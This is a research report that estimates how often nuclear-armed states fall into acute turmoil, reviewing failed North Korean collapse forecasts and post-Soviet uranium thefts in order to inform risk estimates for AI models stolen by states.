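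The panel understood how North Korea might survive. It saw no significant threat to Kim Jong Il's hold on power, and it noted that the country needed only about $300 million a year in extra hard currency, some of which it could earn from arms sales, drug smuggling and counterfeiting. It also expected neighboring countries to keep paying for the regime's survival because they feared its collapse. Most members still expected the regime to collapse, apparently because they could not see how such a broken economy could last.

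Other American officials were more cautious. An April 1996 briefing in Wampler's collection found no serious near-term threat to the regime, and a State Department assessment from about the time of Deutch's testimony found that hunger was causing no serious political problems. These judgments were correct, but far fewer people remember them. Writers who compile old predictions about North Korea usually want to show how wrong the predictions were, so their collections probably make the experts look less accurate than they were.

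### Forecasts about a nuclear-armed North Korea

The predictions continued after the 2006 test:

- **November 2009.** Foster-Carter said that he still felt the regime would "fall at any moment", as quoted by Kay (2009), in *Is Collapse of NK Regime Imminent?* He later wrote that he gave up this view in 2009, so he must have done so within weeks of the interview.
- **December 2011.** Kim Jong Il died, and his son Kim Jong Un, who was in his twenties, inherited the country. Victor Cha, a former White House adviser on Korea, wrote that the regime would not hold together and might come apart within weeks or over several months. Burton (2021), in *Kim Jong-un's decade in power*, quoted this on the tenth anniversary of Kim's rule. The headline, preserved in Sino-NK's *Kim Jong Il Supine, the Opining Commences* (2011), was "China's Newest Province?"
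- **June 2015.** Jamie Metzl, who had worked on plans for a North Korean collapse in the 1990s, predicted that the state would "be gone within a decade". RealClearWorld's *Doomsday* (2015) fixes the date, so his deadline passed in June 2025.
- **January 2017.** Thae Yong-ho, a senior diplomat who had recently defected, said that Kim's "days are numbered", partly because there was no obvious heir. The Diplomat's *The Long History of Predicting North Korea’s Collapse* (2017) adds that he was working for reunification within five years, though that was a goal more than a forecast.

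President Obama said in January 2015 that a regime like North Korea's would collapse "over time". He gave no date, so nobody can prove him wrong.

North Korea has had at least one possible case of turmoil since 2006. In December 2013, Kim Jong Un had his uncle Jang Song-thaek, who managed relations with China, executed. Metzl suggested in *Why North Korea Is Destined to Collapse* (The National Interest, 2015) that the recent executions of senior officials might be early signs of collapse. They look more like Kim removing rivals. The regime accused Jang of plotting a coup, but as with Lin Biao in China, the accusation comes from the side that won, and there is no public evidence that Jang used force or that any unit refused orders. The execution meets this report's definition of acute turmoil only if the charge was true.

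An earlier episode might be a better candidate. Bruce Bennett's 2013 report for RAND, *Preparing for the Possibility of a North Korean Collapse*, cites a South Korean newspaper story saying that Kim survived an assassination attempt in 2012 during a power struggle in a military bureau. The story appears to come from one unnamed source. If it is true, someone used force near the top of a nuclear-armed state and outsiders barely noticed.

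Outsiders have also reported crises that did not exist. In April 2020 Kim missed the celebration of his grandfather's birthday, and news reports suggested that he was gravely ill after surgery. On 1 May Ji Seong-ho, a defector newly elected to South Korea's parliament, said he was 99 percent certain that Kim was dead. The next day state media showed Kim opening a fertilizer factory. The Manila Times (2020) listed earlier false alarms that day, going back to the end of the Korean War in 1953. Ji's claim is unusual in the collection because it included a probability.

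### Planning for loose weapons after a collapse

Some of the best-known work on North Korean collapse is about what would happen if the government fell, not whether it will. *The Collapse of North Korea* (Bennett and Lind, 2011) estimates how many soldiers it would take to stabilize the country. Lind's brief for the Asan Institute lists five missions: keeping order and delivering aid, finding and securing nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, controlling the borders, disarming the North Korean army, and holding a force in reserve against insurgents.

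Bennett and Lind's total was 260,000 to 400,000 ground troops. The political scientist John Sides highlighted their point that this was more than the United States had committed to Iraq and Afghanistan combined. The estimate assumed a fairly benign collapse. Bennett and Lind expected more missions and a need for more troops if the government fell after a war, or if its fall started a civil war. They didn't specify which countries would send the troops.

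The 2013 RAND report describes a worse case, in which an assassin kills Kim Jong Un, no successor is ready, and factions of the leadership fight each other. It assumes that South Korea would intervene with American help and try to unify the country, and that China would probably send troops too. The weapons appeared to be spread over many sites, some of which outsiders had not found. According to DefenceTalk, the report projected that low birth rates would shrink South Korea's army from 22 active divisions to about 12 by 2022.

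These studies are useful for estimating how bad a collapse would be, and they show that outsiders could not count on reaching the weapons quickly. They are much less useful for estimating how likely a collapse is. RAND's summary opens by calling North Korea a "failing state" that could collapse "in the coming months or years", and later refers to a "reasonable probability" without giving a figure. A military planner doesn't need one, because even a 2 percent chance of loose nuclear weapons justifies a plan. But a reader looking for a forecast could easily mistake the urgency for a high probability.

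By 2015 official planners had learned something from Deutch's mistake. *North Korea 2025* (Saunders, Przystup and Helvey, 2016) reports on a US government symposium that considered four futures for the country ten years ahead, the first of which was the status quo.

### The next succession

Thae's argument that Kim had no obvious heir has weakened since 2017. South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) judged in April 2026 that his daughter, Kim Ju Ae, appeared to be next in line. On 1 September it told lawmakers that she was effectively at the stage of being designated successor, according to Park (2026) in the South Korean daily Segye Ilbo. Park adds that state media had shown her shooting and driving a new tank. On 4 December the agency said that Kim also has a younger child, whose sex it does not know. It was still checking whether there is an older son, but believed that any such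 son could not succeed Kim (The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader believed to have child younger than his known daughter* (2026)).

The agency bases its view of the daughter on her public appearances and the protocol around her. She has accompanied her father to missile launches and parades since late 2022. ABC News' *S. Korea trying to learn if Kim Jong Un has a son* (2026) reports that some experts wonder whether elderly officials would obey a woman in a system that only men have led. Others think Kim, at 42, is too young to name an heir, because doing so could weaken him.

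Both could be wrong. Even her name comes from the basketball player Dennis Rodman, who recalled holding her on a visit in 2013. The larger problem is that she is only about 13, whereas the successions of 1994 and 2011 went to adult sons. If Kim died in the next few years, somebody else would presumably have to rule for her, and the earlier successions don't show how the generals would treat a regent. Having an heir this young is therefore much less reassuring about a succession in 2027 than about one in 2045.

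### Three warnings about other arsenals

In December 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the American defense secretary, Dick Cheney, said on television that if the Soviets had 25,000 to 30,000 nuclear weapons and kept control of 99 percent of them, as many as 250 could still get loose. The 99 percent was only an illustration. Because the same guards look after many warheads at once, losses would tend to come in batches or not at all, rather than one warhead at a time as the figure might suggest. Nikolai Sokov found no evidence that any warhead went missing. If none did, the success rate was above 99.99 percent, but the poor records that Alexander Lebed's commission ran into make this less certain.

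In March 2009 David Kilcullen, an Australian counterinsurgency expert who had advised the American military, told the Washington Post that the Pakistani state could collapse within one to six months. Militants held the Swat valley at the time. The army retook its main town that spring, and nothing close to a collapse followed. Kilcullen said only that the state "could" collapse, so his prediction was not strictly false, but his six-month deadline suggested a high risk.

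It is too early to judge the third warning. In January 2023 the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, published a survey of 167 experts, in which 46 percent expected Russia to become a failed state or break up by 2033, and 40 percent expected a breakup. These figures are shares of respondents, though people often quote such results as probabilities. If the 40 percent each put the chance of a breakup at just over half, and everyone else put it at 5 percent, the group's average estimate would be only about 23 percent. The Russian state survived its most serious armed challenge in decades, the Wagner mutiny, five months after the survey came out.

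### What the failures show about base rates

A single failed forecast proves little, especially if the forecaster thought the odds were about even. A dozen forecasts about North Korea aren't a dozen separate tests, because they all concern the same regime. Still, its long survival is hard to reconcile with the pessimists' views. If the CIA panel's majority meant at least an even chance of collapse within five years, that implies a risk of at least about 13 percent a year. At a constant 13 percent, the regime would have had only about a 2 percent chance of lasting from late 1997 until now. The panel could fairly answer that it was judging a country in the middle of a famine and that the risk fell afterward.

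By the same calculation, if North Korea had faced a 5 percent risk each year of acute turmoil, such as a coup attempt or a mutiny, it would still have had a 36 percent chance of getting through the twenty years since its first nuclear test without any. So although the quiet years are good evidence against the idea that the regime is always about to fall, they are weak evidence that it is as stable as Britain.

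Several writers blame the failed predictions on wishful thinking. David Straub, a former American diplomat, recalled that experts visiting Tokyo in the 1990s gave the regime between a few months and two years. Robert Kelly, a political scientist in South Korea, also blames his own field, because many of its theories predict that a country like North Korea must change or collapse. Foster-Carter reasoned in a similar way in 1992, working from the fall of the other communist states to what had to follow in North Korea. He might have done better to start with how often a ruling family with a loyal army loses power.

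Experts have also failed to predict collapses that did happen, which was a bigger mistake. As Eberstadt points out, the collapse of the communist governments of Eastern Europe between 1989 and 1991 surprised almost all informed Western observers. Few foresaw the Soviet breakup either. Somebody who concluded from North Korea that predictions of collapse are always wrong would have been confident in 1988 that the Soviet Union would survive. Experts seem to have been poor at telling which state would fall, which is a reason to give less weight to their judgments about particular countries and more to the base rate. The base rate would not have predicted the Soviet breakup either, but it would have been a reason not to put the chance at zero.

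Eberstadt also points out that a state can come very close to falling without outsiders ever finding out, and a list of collapses would miss such cases. His example is the Ottoman Empire in March 1915, when a British and French fleet attacked the straits leading to Constantinople, lost three ships to mines and did not resume the attack. According to the accounts he cites, the defenders had nearly run out of shells that could pierce the ships' armor, and officials were already evacuating the capital. The danger came from a foreign navy rather than a mutiny, but outsiders could miss a near-collapse from either cause. Eberstadt thinks nobody can tell whether North Korea came similarly close in the 1990s until its archives open.

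Defenders of the warnings could reply that they were useful because people acted on them. In *How Dangerous?*, a critique of nuclear alarmism, the historian Gavin (2020) calls the record of nuclear predictions abysmal but concedes that costly policies may have prevented the disasters, which he considers hard to prove or disprove. For North Korea, there is at least documentary evidence that governments tried. According to a State Department memo of December 1996, the United States and South Korea had cooperated to prevent a sudden collapse because it would bring unacceptable military risks and economic costs.

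Outside money may well explain why North Korea's economy stopped shrinking. According to Eberstadt, the country imported about twice as much in 2003 as in 1998, although it still exported very little. Its trade deficit averaged under $600 million a year during the famine and about $1.2 billion a year in 2000–03. Eberstadt, who disliked the aid policies, attributes much of the increase to aid and payments from South Korea, the United States, Japan and Europe, along with illegal business. Most of the money came after the worst of the famine, so it cannot explain how the regime got through 1996 and 1997.

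In the Soviet case, the most useful precaution was the withdrawal of tactical weapons. Moscow had begun it in 1990, so the warnings of late 1991 could not have prompted it. Outside pressure mattered more for the weapons that remained.

If outside help did prevent some crises, the historical rate is lower than it would have been otherwise, and it applies to states that other governments were trying to keep stable. Those governments acted partly because they knew about the weapons. If a state kept a stolen AI model secret, other governments might still help it in a crisis, but they wouldn't know to ask who was guarding the model.

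## How often does a nuclear-armed state fall into acute turmoil?

The usual summary of how often nuclear-armed states fall into crisis is the share of them that have ever had one, which ignores the years without a crisis. In the introduction to Sokolski and Tertrais, Tertrais counts nine states that have built nuclear weapons. Four of them (China, France, Pakistan and the Soviet Union or Russia) had severe political crises that affected the security or control of the weapons. That is 44 percent, which he describes as "nearly 50 percent".

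### What "nearly 50 percent" leaves out

Tertrais does not count Israel. Including it lowers the share to four in ten.

His list of ten upheavals also includes three that happened before the country had nuclear weapons: Pakistan's coups of 1958 and 1977 and the French crisis of 1958. He counts the Soviet Union twice for 1991, once for the attempted coup and once for the breakup, and he also counts France's loss of Algeria in 1962 as a breakup. Dropping the three early entries doesn't change his total of four states, because each had at least one crisis after it had nuclear weapons, but it leaves less evidence for that total.

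The bigger problem is that the share ignores how long each state has held nuclear weapons. By 2013, when the volume appeared, the United States had held them for 68 years and North Korea for seven, yet each counts as one state without a crisis. The share can also only rise over time, unless new states build weapons. It can still be converted to a rough annual rate. Tertrais's nine states had held weapons for an average of about 38 years, and a steady risk of 1.5 percent a year would leave about 44 percent of states with at least one crisis over that period. So "nearly 50 percent" and "1.5 percent a year" can describe the same history, though the first sounds far more alarming.

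That share isn't unusual either, since roughly half of the world's countries have had at least one coup since 1950, according to the London School of Economics' *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a summary of research by its students.

### Ten states and about 505 state-years

The annual rate is the number of episodes divided by the number of state-years, where one state-year is one state holding nuclear weapons for one year. The table below gives each state's total as 2026 minus its start year, which is accurate to within a year.

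| State | Start year | State-years to end of 2026 | Strict count | Added by the broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 81 | none | none |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 1949 | 77 | 1990–91, 1993, 2023 | none |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 74 | none | none |
| France | 1960 | 66 | 1961 | none |
| China | 1964 | 62 | 1966–69 | 1971, 1976, 1989 |
| Israel | 1967 | 59 | none | none |
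| South Africa | about 1980 (to about 1990) | 10 | none | none |
| India | 1998 (or 1974) | 28 (or 52) | none | none |
| Pakistan | 1998 (or 1987) | 28 (or 39) | 1999 | 1988, 1993, 2007–08, 2022–23 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 20 | none | none |
| **Total** | | **505 (or 540)** | **6** | **7 more** |

Most of the start years are the dates of first tests, which Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear* lists for eight states. Israel has never announced a test. Wellerstein says only that it is widely thought to have had weapons since the 1960s, while according to Bunk, a history website, it crossed the nuclear threshold in 1967. South Africa built a small arsenal in the 1980s and dismantled it as apartheid was ending, so it had no nuclear weapons when power changed hands in 1994.

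It is harder to date when India and Pakistan became nuclear-armed. India exploded a device in 1974 but called it peaceful, and did not test again until 1998. Pakistan also first tested in 1998, but it could probably have assembled a weapon by about 1987. The political scientists Jo and Gartzke warn that secrecy makes it controversial whether a given state has nuclear weapons. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) lists his dates beside those of other scholars because they so often disagree. He also counts ten states that acquired deliverable weapons.

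These disagreements have little effect on the rate. The earlier dates for India and Pakistan add 35 state-years, which lowers the strict rate from 1.2 percent a year to 1.1. The table excludes Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan because they inherited their weapons rather than building them. Including them would add perhaps a dozen state-years.

### Six episodes or thirteen?

The estimated rate depends more on which episodes are counted than on which dates are used. The strict count includes only clear cases of acute turmoil: attempts to seize power by force, mutinies, and breakdowns of authority that went beyond a single region. Six episodes qualify: France in 1961, China from 1966 to 1969, the Soviet Union in 1990–91, Russia in 1993, Pakistan in 1999 and Russia in 2023. Six episodes in 505 state-years is about 1.2 percent a year, or one per state every 84 years.

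The broad count adds seven episodes that come close to the definition or might meet it if more were known:

- **China, 1971.** Lin Biao's alleged plot counts if the official story is true.
- **China, 1976.** A month after Mao's death, guards loyal to his successor arrested his widow and three of her allies. The winners already held the top posts, so they were not seizing power in the ordinary sense, but they did use armed men to settle who would rule. Of the seven, this one has the best claim to be in the strict count.
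- **China, 1989.** The army crushed mass protests in Beijing. The commander of one army group, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops into the city, but the troops went without him.
- **Pakistan, 1988 and 1993.** Nobody used force to take power after Zia's plane crash, or when the army chief pressed the president and prime minister to resign.
- **Pakistan, 2007–08 and 2022–23.** Militants took over the Swat valley during the first of these crises, and rioters broke into army headquarters during the second.

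That makes 13 episodes. Two of them happened before Pakistan's first test, so the broad count has to use the earlier start dates. Thirteen episodes in 540 state-years is about 2.4 percent per state per year.

However, the broad count is applied unevenly. It draws heavily on China and Pakistan, whose crises have attracted the most attention from people interested in nuclear security. If the fall of Swat counts, so should Russia's loss of control over Chechnya in the 1990s. The reported attack on Kim Jong Un in 2012 and the plot his uncle supposedly led in 2013 also belong if Lin's alleged plot does. Adding those three, India's Emergency of 1975 and the storming of the US Capitol in 2021 would bring the total to 18 and the rate to 3.3 percent. The strict count is preferable mainly because a broad one has no clear cutoff for which events to include.

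The strict count leaves out Chechnya and Swat because losing one region did not put command of the whole army in doubt. Someone who counts the loss of a region would get eight episodes, or 1.6 percent a year.

### The Poisson interval

Six is a small number, and luck could easily have made it four or nine. The standard way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of events when they occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the expected number of episodes is μ, the probability of seeing exactly k is

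P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. Suppose the true expected number for 505 state-years was six. History would then have produced exactly six episodes only about 16 percent of the time. It would have produced three or fewer about 15 percent of the time, and ten or more about 8 percent of the time.

Nobody knows the true expected number, so we have to estimate it from the six episodes that happened. The chance of seeing six or more would be 2.5 percent if the expected number were 2.2, and the chance of seeing six or fewer would be 2.5 percent if it were 13.1. Those two values are the ends of a 95 percent interval. Dividing them by 505 gives annual rates of about 0.4 and 2.6 percent. For the broad count, the same method gives 1.3 to 4.1 percent.

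The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for uncertainty about whether China in 1976 should count or whether historians have missed an episode in North Korea. It also assumes that every state-year carries the same risk, which is false, since the Soviet Union was much more likely to fall into turmoil in 1990 than in 1975. In the LSE study of 150 countries over four decades, rapid political and economic change predicted coups more reliably than long-run conditions did.

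Three of the six episodes also began within 20 months of the state's first test (14 months in France, 19 in China and 17 in Pakistan). The ten states together spent only about 17 state-years in that early period, so chance alone would rarely put three episodes there. But it is easy to find some pattern in six events after the fact, and Pakistan's episode no longer falls in the early period if its exposure starts in 1987. A causal link is also hard to see in France, where officers rebelled over Algeria, and in China, where Mao launched the Cultural Revolution against his rivals. A link is more plausible in Pakistan, because the tests may have emboldened the generals who sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, and the failure of that operation turned the prime minister and the army chief against each other.

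The rate of 1.2 percent is the chance that turmoil *begins* in a given year. A forecast of whether a state will be in turmoil at some point in a randomly chosen year needs a higher rate, about 2 percent, because some episodes continue into later years. China's ran through four calendar years, and the six episodes together fell in ten of the 505 state-years.

### Borderline cases

In August 1974, as President Nixon was about to resign over Watergate, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House. If he did, he was interfering with the president's control of nuclear use without clear legal authority. The episode does not count as turmoil because nobody used force and no unit rebelled, but it shows that control of nuclear use can be in doubt even in a year that this measure counts as quiet.

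**Washington, January 2021.** On 6 January a crowd of President Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying his election defeat. The Cline Center (2022), a research institute at the University of Illinois, classes the day as both an attempted coup by dissidents and an attempted auto-coup, in which a leader in office seizes powers he is not entitled to. It added the second label almost two years later. Its director told the Illinois News Bureau that evidence had accumulated that Trump was actively involved in trying to displace the authority of Congress, and that no single fact had decided the matter.

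This is the hardest case to leave out. The strict count excludes it because no part of the armed forces joined the crowd or wavered, so the people guarding nuclear weapons never had to choose a side. That line is reasonable, but someone who accepts the Cline Center's classification could fairly count seven episodes, which would make the rate 1.4 percent a year, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.9. The riot still raised worries about the weapons. Two days later, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi announced that she had asked the country's top general about precautions against the president ordering a nuclear strike.

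**India's Emergency, 1975–77.** After a court overturned her election to parliament, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi jailed her opponents and ruled by decree for 21 months. This was at most an auto-coup, since she already held power and the army obeyed her throughout. It is relevant only if India is counted as nuclear-armed from its first nuclear test in 1974.

**China's military purges, 2023–26.** Xi Jinping replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, in 2023. He then removed two defense ministers and, in 2025, one of the two vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission. In January 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of the other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia. There is no public evidence that anyone resisted by force or refused an order, so for now the purges look like a ruler removing people he distrusts. They are still worrying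 because they targeted the people who would carry out a nuclear order. If it emerges that some of these officers were plotting against Xi, or that Xi thought so, the purges may look more like the Lin Biao affair of 1971.

Iran has enriched uranium to near weapons grade, but there is no public evidence that it has built a weapon, so it has no state-years in the table. Adding it would mean adding every other state that holds material a bomb could use, including very stable ones such as Japan. Iran is still relevant to what happens to dangerous property in a crisis, because after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, international inspectors could no longer verify where its most highly enriched uranium was.

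Neither count includes foiled plots, such as that of the Pakistani officers whom the army arrested in 1995 before they acted. A state with an efficient secret police will have many foiled plots and few coup attempts, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a state with few attempts is stable or just good at catching plotters.

### Testing the estimate

The table shows how the rate changes under different rules.

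| Rule | Episodes | State-years | Rate per year | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict count | 6 | 505 | 1.2% | 0.4–2.6% |
| Strict count, earlier start dates | 6 | 540 | 1.1% | 0.4–2.4% |
| Broad count | 13 | 540 | 2.4% | 1.3–4.1% |
| Russia in 1993 treated as part of the Soviet collapse | 5 | 505 | 1.0% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Soviet events of 1990–91 split into three | 8 | 505 | 1.6% | 0.7–3.1% |
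| Without the Soviet Union and Russia | 3 | 428 | 0.7% | 0.1–2.0% |
| China, Russia and North Korea only | 4 | 159 | 2.5% | 0.7–6.4% |
| 2000–2026 only | 1 | 236 | 0.4% | 0.0–2.4% |

The rate depends more on the Soviet Union and Russia than on any other state. Excluding them lowers it by about 40 percent, while excluding any other single state leaves it between 1.0 and 1.4 percent. The Soviet events are also the hardest to count. The unrest in Baku, the August coup and the breakup could be three episodes, or stages of one collapse that ended only with the shelling of the Russian parliament in October 1993. The Poisson method assumes that episodes are independent, and these were not, so the true uncertainty is somewhat wider than the intervals show.

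For a forecast about stolen AI models, the row for China, Russia and North Korea may be the most relevant, since these are the nuclear-armed autocracies most often accused of large-scale hacking. Their combined rate is about twice the overall rate, but with only six episodes in total, this is only limited evidence that they are riskier. The three states account for 31 percent of the state-years, and if the episodes were spread randomly across state-years, four or more would fall in these states about 8 percent of the time. North Korea contributes 20 state-years and no known episodes, but it is also where outsiders would be most likely to miss one.

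The years since 2000 look calmer, with only the Wagner mutiny on the strict list. If the underlying rate had stayed at 1.2 percent, we would expect 2.8 episodes since 2000, but there would still be about a 23 percent chance of seeing one or none. The record is too short to tell whether nuclear-armed states have become more stable or have been lucky.

The historical record suggests that turmoil begins in a typical nuclear-armed state in about 1 or 2 years out of every 100. An annual rate of 0.5 or 3 percent could also fit the record, but a rate of 0.1 or 10 percent is very hard to reconcile with it.

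### Coup attempts worldwide

These rates look low compared with those for the whole world. The standard dataset on coups, from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The dataset lists 457 attempts in 94 states. About half of the attempts succeeded, and only 12 were in Europe.

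By 2023 the updated dataset had 491 coup attempts in about 12,000 country-years, or roughly 4 percent a year. Powell and Thyne announced in August 2026 that substantial revisions were coming, so the exact figure will change.

The 1.2 percent for nuclear-armed states counts turmoil, which is a wider category than coups, so it can't be compared directly with this 4 percent. The Cultural Revolution was not an attempt to unseat the chief executive, since Mao started it. Wagner's stated targets were the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, and Powell and Thyne exclude mutinies that do not challenge the top leader. They also exclude leaders who seize extra powers for themselves, which is how the Russian crisis of 1993 began. That leaves three clear coup attempts in nuclear-armed states: France in 1961, the Soviet Union in 1991 and Pakistan in 1999, the only one that succeeded.

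Three coup attempts in 505 state-years is about 0.6 percent a year. At the worldwide rate of about 4 percent, there would have been about 20. Counting Russia in 1993 and 2023 as coup attempts would raise the total to only five, and the upper end of the Poisson interval would be 2.3 percent, still well below the worldwide rate. Nuclear-armed states have therefore had a far lower rate of coup attempts than other states, and chance is not a plausible explanation.

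The worldwide figure is less reliable than it looks. Powell and Thyne merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 candidate events, many of them duplicates. They threw out hundreds, including 171 for which they could find no evidence, 167 in which nobody had openly tried to take power, and 153 that were really rebel fighting. The Soviet coup attempt of 1991, which had more nuclear weapons at stake than any other, was one of a handful of cases that appeared on none of the 14 lists.

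Other researchers count coups differently. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts from 1945 to early 2026, together nearly 80 percent more than Powell and Thyne, along with 281 conspiracies. In *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook*, Marshall and Marshall (2019) count a coup as successful only if the new ruler lasts a month, and they list plots and alleged plots separately. They trust their list of successful coups and are progressively less sure of the rest. The gap between these datasets is about as large as the gap between the strict and broad counts for nuclear-armed states. Having hundreds of cases narrows the statistical interval, but researchers still disagree about what counts as a case.

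### State-failure data

Data on state failure seem a better match for acute turmoil, because they cover more than coups. The best-known list is the *Consolidated Problem Set, Historical State Armed Conflicts and Regime Crises, 1955-2018*, from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. It covers ethnic wars, revolutionary wars, mass killings by governments, and "adverse regime changes", meaning sharp turns toward autocracy or near-total collapses of central authority.

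China's entries show why this list cannot simply replace the strict count. Since China's first nuclear test, the task force has recorded three periods of crisis there: May 1966 to March 1975, July 1988 to December 1998, and July 2009 to June 2015. By this measure, China was in crisis for nearly half of its time as a nuclear-armed state to the end of 2018, or about 25 of 54 years.

Most of that was violence in Xinjiang. It was serious for the people living there, and the Lop Nor test site is in the same region, but there is no sign that it put command of the army in doubt. The task force includes the 1989 Beijing protests in the second period, under the same entry as the Uighur unrest. It records no adverse regime change in China after 1964, even during the Cultural Revolution. Counting everything in its widest category would therefore make turmoil in China look almost routine, and counting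 only adverse regime changes would leave out the Cultural Revolution, the worst episode.

### Do nuclear weapons make states stable?

Coups are rare in nuclear-armed states, perhaps because nuclear weapons make a state more stable, or perhaps because stable states are the ones that manage to build them.

Nuclear weapons may help keep a state stable. They deter invasion, so a government that has them is less likely to lose a war that would bring it down. Officers might hesitate to start a civil war in a country with nuclear warheads. Foreign governments may also work harder to keep a nuclear-armed state from collapsing. In the 1990s, for example, Western governments lent Russia money and helped pay to secure its weapons.

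If these effects were strong, unstable states should have become calmer after they got the bomb. Pakistan had two coups in the 51 years between its independence and its first test, and one in the 28 years since, which is just under 4 percent a year in both periods. That is very few coups to judge from, but there is no sign of improvement. The United States, Britain and India had no coups before or after they built their weapons. France became much more stable after 1961, but the end of the Algerian war explains this better than the bomb does. The Soviet Union fell apart while it had tens of thousands of warheads.

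The evidence for selection is stronger. Building a bomb takes money, skilled people and usually a decade or more of steady political support. Bleek finds that 31 countries at least explored a weapons program, 17 started one and only ten ended up with weapons. Argentina, which has had 20 coup attempts since 1950, kept its nuclear options open for years but never built a weapon. Wealth probably matters too, since richer countries have fewer coups whether or not they want a bomb. The type of government does not explain the whole gap, since even states dominated by a single party, as China is, have had coup attempts at a rate of roughly 3 percent a year.

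The states that acquire nuclear weapons are not always the stable ones. A ruler who fears his own generals may deliberately weaken the army by dividing its command and promoting loyal officers over able ones. He may then want nuclear weapons to make up for the army's weakness. Some of the governments most eager for a bomb could therefore be among the most likely to face a coup. Instability makes a bomb harder to build, but China and Pakistan both kept their programs going through severe political turmoil.

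Why nuclear-armed states have few coups matters for stolen AI models. If the main reason is that these states are rich and well organized, the low rate should also apply to states able to steal and run a frontier model. If the weapons themselves keep the states stable, it might not, because a secret model deters nobody and gives foreign governments no special reason to help keep the state stable. The record favors the first explanation. Most of the states likely to steal a frontier model also already have nuclear weapons, so they would keep whatever stability the weapons provide.

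## When turmoil came, what escaped from state control?

A political crisis in a state with a stolen AI model is dangerous mainly because the model might get out. In nuclear-armed states, whether something got out depended on what it was. No state is known to have lost an intact nuclear weapon in a political crisis. Kilograms of bomb material did leave Soviet-built nuclear sites, though mostly after the Soviet Union dissolved. Warhead plans leaked from Pakistan, but coups played no part in the leak.

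### No lost weapons in six episodes

Tertrais writes in Sokolski and Tertrais that there has been no known transfer of a working nuclear device to anyone since 1945. All six episodes in the strict count therefore ended without a lost weapon, but six episodes are too few to show that the risk is low.

Suppose that every episode carries the same chance, p, that the state loses at least one weapon, and that the episodes are independent. The chance of getting through six of them without a loss is then (1 − p)⁶. If p were 10 percent, this would happen 53 percent of the time, so the clean record would be unremarkable. It would still happen 5 percent of the time if p were 39 percent. So the record is compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a chance of loss of up to about 39 percent per episode. For the 13 episodes of the broad count, the limit is about 21 percent. (With no losses there is only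 an upper limit to calculate, so the whole 5 percent goes at that end.)

The lower figure is less reassuring than it looks, because several of the extra episodes, such as Beijing in 1989, hardly tested the guards. Bringing the limit down to 5 percent would require 59 episodes without a loss. If each of the nine nuclear-armed states has a 1.2 percent chance of entering turmoil each year, the remaining 53 episodes would take about 500 years.

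The true chance could be far below 39 percent. The record sets no lower limit, so nobody can tell from it whether the chance is 1 percent or one in a million. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves more generally that, without some assumption about how the probabilities are distributed, nobody can reliably estimate the chance of a kind of outcome that has not yet appeared to within a given percentage of its true value. The calculation here assumes that all six episodes were equally dangerous, which is plainly false. It also assumes that somebody would have noticed a loss, and for about four years in the 1990s Russia might not have.

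### The thefts that followed the Soviet collapse

Leonid Smirnov, an employee at the Luch nuclear fuel plant in Podolsk, southwest of Moscow, committed the first known theft of weapons-grade material from the former Soviet Union. In 1992 inflation reached an estimated 2,200 percent and his salary became almost worthless. He had read in the press that highly enriched uranium, one of the two materials from which a nuclear bomb can be made, sold for large sums.

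Over five months, Smirnov took home 1.5 kilograms of uranium, 50 to 70 grams at a time, and kept it in a jar on his balcony. Sokov explains why nobody noticed in his chapter of Sokolski and Tertrais. The plant's accounts allowed for a small natural loss during processing, and each theft fell within that allowance. Smirnov's colleagues often left him alone with the uranium while they went out to smoke. The gates had no radiation monitors, and the guards did not search employees.

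Sokov writes that police caught Smirnov by accident. Smirnov was on his way to look for a buyer in Moscow when he ran into three friends at the railway station, just as police were arresting them for something else. According to *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, police arrested him because they suspected him of stealing equipment from Luch. In both versions, nobody knew that uranium was missing.

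The Soviet system for protecting nuclear material had worked fairly well against the threats it was built for, foreign spies and commandos. A Soviet thief would have had nobody to sell to and could not have left the country. By 1992 employees could travel, the police were weaker, and people who had once been well paid needed money.

More thefts followed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, keeps a database of incidents that governments have confirmed. In Sokolski and Tertrais, Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, reproduces its 18 entries for highly enriched uranium and plutonium from 1993 to 2007, three of which were accidental losses. The table below shows the largest cases. It also includes two thefts that are not in the database, Smirnov's and one by two naval servicemen that The Christian Science Monitor's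 *Trafficking of nuclear material* describes.

| Place and date | Amount | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Podolsk, October 1992 | 1.5 kg of uranium | Smirnov |
| Andreeva Guba naval base, 1993 | 1.8 kg of uranium | Two servicemen |
| St. Petersburg, March 1994 | 2.97 kg of uranium | A man who stole it from a nuclear facility |
| Munich airport, August 1994 | 363 g of plutonium | Smugglers |
| Prague, December 1994 | 2.73 kg of uranium | Smugglers |
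| Moscow, June 1995 | 1.7 kg of uranium | A man who stole it from a nuclear facility |

The uranium totals about 10.7 kilograms, too little for a first bomb by the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235.

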